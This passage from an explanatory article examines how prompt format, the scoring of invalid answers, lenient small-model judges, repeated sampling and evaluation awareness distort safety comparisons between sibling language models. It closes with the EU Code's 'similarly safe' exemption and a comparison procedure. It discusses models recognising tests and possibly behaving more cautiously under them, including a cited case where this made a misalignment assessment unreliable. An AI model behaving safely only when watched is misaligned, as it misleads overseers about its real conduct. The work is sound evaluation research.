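The small model costs less to run, so an evaluator might test it alone and apply the result to its larger sibling. In format A, this gives an estimate of 6% for the large model's share of unsafe answers, when the true figure is 10%. Testing the small model in both formats wouldn't help much, because the evaluator would conclude that format B more than doubles the large model's share, when it barely changes it.

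A developer might instead test its strongest model thoroughly and assume that weaker versions must be less dangerous. This is reasonable for some risks, because a model that can't plan a cyberattack in any format won't be much help with one. But a weaker model may refuse less consistently. In the example, the developer would see the large model's 10% and 11%, conclude that format hardly matters, and miss the small model's 14%.

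Evaluators can also rank a whole family on one fixed prompt, but the order can depend on the prompt's format. Here the small model looks safer in format A and the large one in format B. If format B had added 4 points to both rates, the order would have stayed the same. Gringras found a similar reversal between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two strong models from different developers, on questions about sycophancy.

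### Invalid answers and refusals

Invalid answers can change a comparison even within one format. Suppose that a small model gives 20 unsafe and 60 invalid answers to 200 prompts, and a large one gives 28 unsafe and 2 invalid. The share of unsafe answers depends on what the evaluator does with the invalid ones:

| Invalid answers | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 20/200 = 10% | 28/200 = 14% |
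| Left out | 20/140 ≈ 14.3% | 28/198 ≈ 14.1% |
| Counted as unsafe | 80/200 = 40% | 30/200 = 15% |

The large model looks worse than the small one in the top row, about equal in the middle row and much better in the bottom row. The data show only that the small model's rate is between 10% and 40% and the large model's is between 14% and 15%.

Leaving out the invalid answers assumes that they would have been unsafe as often as the valid ones. That would be wrong if, for example, the small model gave invalid answers mainly to long technical requests that it would otherwise have answered unsafely. If just 8 of its 60 invalid answers would otherwise have been unsafe, the small model would match the large model's 28 unsafe answers.

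Published tests differ in how they score unreadable or incoherent answers. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, asked models whether each of 400 prompts came from a test or from ordinary use, and excluded unreadable answers. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave a readable answer to only 60% of the prompts and got 50.8% of those right, or about 122. Its accuracy on all 400 could be anywhere from 30.5% to 70.5%, depending on how many of the unreadable answers would have been correct. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, counts incoherent responses as failures, which makes a model that often gives them look less safe.

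Answers that neither refuse nor comply cause similar trouble. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model 2,587 tasks, once as real and once as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% under the hypothetical framing, while compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%). Nearly all the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, which made up more than 70% of the total under both framings, so whether the model became less safe depends on what those answers contained.

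A refusal is also different from an inability to answer. A model that refuses a harmful request passes the test, but one that produces garbled text might still give a harmful answer after a retry, with a higher token limit or in a simpler format. Scoring programs can confuse the two. If a prompt requires JSON and the model refuses in an ordinary sentence, a program that checks the format first will record an invalid answer rather than a refusal.

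Harmless requests of the same length and format can help to separate refusals from format failures. If a model gives invalid answers to 30% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, it probably can't handle the format. If the figures are 30% and 2%, the harmful content is causing most of the invalid answers, and many of them may be refusals that the scoring program failed to recognize.

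### Small models as judges

Evaluators often use a language model to sort answers into safe and unsafe. A small model is cheap to run and keeps sensitive conversations on the evaluator's own computer. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, tested seven open models in this role. The models graded chatbot replies from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations on scales such as empathy and crisis handling, using the same instructions that three commercial models had received.

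| Judge | Readable output | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | not given |
| Mistral Nemo | 47% | not given |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | not given |
| Phi-4 | Nearly all | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Nearly all | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | Nearly all | 2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Nearly all | 31% |

The Qwen models are more dangerous as judges than Llama because their output looks fine, whereas an evaluator would soon notice that Llama's was unreadable. Qwen3 14B marked 0.5% of the full set of 3,000 replies as failures, compared with 14.9% based on the commercial judges' combined scores. Suppose that one model in a family gives unsafe answers 10% of the time and another 30%. A judge that catches 2% of unsafe answers and raises no false alarms would report rates of 0.2% and 0.6%, and both models would seem safe.

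Keeman and Keeman attribute this leniency to how developers train each family rather than to size, since the two Qwen models behaved almost identically. But both caught almost nothing, so the comparison had little room to show an effect of size. Their better evidence is that extra training raised the share of failures that Gemma 4 caught from 22% to 49% without making the model any larger. (The 22% is lower than the table's 31% because the reference scores and the set of replies differ.)

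These percentages measure agreement with stronger models more than accuracy. The reference scores come from the three commercial judges, which disagreed with each other. In conversations about a crisis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8% of replies as failures and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7%, so changing the judge could change the measured failure rate threefold. For training, Keeman and Keeman weighted the judges' scores using one psychologist's ratings. They also released the trained model, so they have an interest in showing that the alternatives fail.

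Format affected the trained judge too. The first version usually ended its JSON before the last field, which should have recorded whether the user was in crisis. Its agreement with the reference on that question fell from 0.65 to 0.03, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the next version, Keeman and Keeman moved the field earlier, and agreement rose to 0.84.

### Recognizing a test from its layout

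The smaller model has been more likely to go wrong so far, but format could also matter more for a stronger model if it recognizes a test from the layout and behaves more cautiously. It might notice lettered options, for example, which are common in benchmarks but rare in ordinary requests. In that case, rewriting a benchmark as ordinary chat would make the stronger model's answers less safe, while a weaker model that didn't notice the test would behave the same in both formats.

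*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that this ability rises steadily with size across 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. The study used *probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's hidden states, and kept the best result from all of a model's layers. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score. The study also left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend. The measure is also sensitive to format, since GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat template than with two others.

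Manek included six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found no steady rise in either Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2. The table gives the best probe score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models' accuracy when asked directly.

| Family | Sizes | Probe score | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.71 → 0.79 → 0.79 → 0.69 → 0.75 → 0.73 | 56.0% → 49.2% → 47.5% → 59.0% → 61.5% → 58.8% |
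| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.76 → 0.66 → 0.59 | 77.0% → 61.0% → 50.7% |

In a different test, Nayan and colleagues had 37 open models judge whether whole conversations came from evaluations. Scores rose weakly with size, by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, so two models from the same family could differ more at the same size than at very different sizes. Performance seems to depend as much on the test as on the model, since the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B was among the best of the 37, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was the worst of its family in Manek's test.

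Models rarely mention in their answers that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for signs of such awareness. GPT-5.4 found some sign in 5.4% of responses from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 5.3% from the 32-billion-parameter version. For Olmo 3, the share rose from 3.2% at 7 billion parameters to 6.1% at 32 billion. Nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

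Layout seems to drive much of what these tests detect. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from user requests. When a language model rewrote the user requests as benchmark questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal style without changing their structure had almost no effect. A second probe, trained on both kinds of content in both layouts, mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. The model's hidden states therefore contain information about more than layout, but the usual way of training a probe doesn't isolate it. Nayan and colleagues used the same data to test the models' own judgments, and the best score fell from 0.71 to 0.62.

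The evidence that recognizing a test makes open models behave more safely is much weaker. Neither of Devbunova's probes labelled any prompts from two standard sets of harmful requests as tests. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. Compliance fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when they were told that the situation was real, although it should have risen if they were behaving well only for tests.

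Two more of their results count against the concern that models behave more safely when they recognise a test. Models that were better at identifying tests tended to change their behaviour less when the framing changed (a rank correlation of −0.79, or −0.77 after adjusting for size). When the researchers pushed the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B towards the pattern associated with tests, the model complied with more harmful requests. Random changes to the hidden states had no such effect.

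The strongest commercial models may differ. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Such a model's results on prompts formatted like a benchmark may be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use, and an even poorer guide to the behavior of a model in the same family that doesn't notice the test.

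### Rewording and repeating safety prompts

Participants in a five-day project in 2026 tested 14 models of varying strength by rewording prompts about honesty, persuasion and sycophancy in 26 ways. They expected the safety behaviour of stronger models to change less, but the results were too noisy to show any clear relationship. The project used only two or three original prompts per topic, and many scores were close to the minimum or maximum before any rewording.

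One pattern did fit their expectation. Presenting a question as hypothetical made the models more sycophantic, and it affected weaker models more. But this was one of many combinations of topic and wording tested, and a few older Llama models produced most of the trend. Nayan and colleagues also found that hypothetical framing made some models more compliant. Compliance rose by 30 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, but the average across their 35 models barely changed.

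Some of this noise comes from models giving different answers to the same prompt. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the small Gemma 3n E4B on about 225 safety prompts, running each prompt three times, as a typical benchmark might, and then up to 100 times. Among models with similar scores in the short test, failure rates in the long test differed by up to a factor of two, and the models' ranking changed.

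Three attempts can easily miss an occasional failure. If a model gives an unsafe answer to one prompt 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no failure is

three attempts: 0.95³ ≈ 86%

100 attempts: 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

Broadwater concludes that short tests systematically underestimate how often models fail. Short tests do underestimate how many prompts can ever produce a failure, but if every attempt has the same chance of failing, three attempts per prompt still give the right average failure rate in expectation, with more uncertainty than a long test. The models' order may also have changed partly because the two tests are scored differently. The benchmark-style score gives half a point for a refusal or partial compliance, while the long test measures the share of failures.

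The study's four models come from four different families, so it can't show whether smaller models are less consistent than larger ones in the same family. Its results do explain why a single answer per prompt is weak evidence that two models in the same family differ, especially when unsafe answers are rare.

### What the EU code accepts

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign the code must have independent outside evaluators test each model unless they can show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

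According to the same article, a claim of similar safety rests on comparable benchmark results and other similarities, such as in architecture. Developers usually have this information only about their own models, so the exemption is likely to matter most within a model family. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for models counted as "similarly safe or safer".

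Similar benchmark results only weakly support this claim if they come from a single format. In Fan's math tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored within a point of each other in free text but 36 points apart with JSON under the same token limit. If safety scores can diverge in the same way, a model could be exempted from outside testing based on free-text results alone, even though it is much less safe in the format that customers use. Comparing the models' architectures is unlikely to reveal the problem, since models in the same family often share much of their architecture.

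### A procedure for comparing siblings

The following steps would let an evaluator find out whether format affects two siblings differently instead of assuming that it doesn't.

1. Choose the formats before seeing any results, and give every model the same ones with the same token limit. Include at least one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like an ordinary request. Someone should check that each version still asks for the same thing, as Nayan and colleagues recommend.

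2. Sort every answer as safe, unsafe or invalid. Look for refusals before checking the format, so that a refusal in the wrong format isn't counted as invalid. Use one judge for all the models, and have people check a sample of each model's answers. The sample should include answers that the judge called safe, because that is where a lenient judge's mistakes will be.

3. Add harmless requests in the same formats as a capability control. These show how often each model can produce a usable answer when it has no reason to refuse. A model that fails many of them hasn't shown that it is safe in that format.

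4. Send some prompts several times without changing them, to measure how much the verdicts vary by themselves. An effect of format should exceed this variation. In Nayan and colleagues' control, which used identical harmless prompts, the measured rates differed by less than 1 percentage point.

5. Test whether the effect of format differs between the models. It isn't enough to find a significant effect in one model and none in the other. In the example at the start of this section, the difference between the two effects is

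   (14 − 6) − (11 − 10) = 7 percentage points.

If there were 200 prompts, and changing the format changed 24 of the small model's verdicts and 10 of the large model's, the standard errors of the two effects would be about √24/200 ≈ 2.4 points and √10/200 ≈ 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the effects has a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The small model starts below the large one and ends above it, so its increase is also larger in log-odds or any other unit. When many answers are invalid, the calculation should be repeated with all of them counted as safe and then as unsafe, in every combination of model and format.

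6. Report each model's results as a range. For each format, the lower end counts invalid answers as safe and the upper end counts them as unsafe. The full range runs from the lowest of these figures to the highest, and the margin of error should be given separately. For the 200 prompts with invalid answers, the ranges are 10% to 40% for the small model and 14% to 15% for the large one, and the report shouldn't rank them. A developer who wants to claim that a sibling is similarly safe should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, such as 3 points. The claim holds only if the sibling's unsafe rate exceeds the tested model's by less than that in every format, even after allowing for invalid answers and sampling error.
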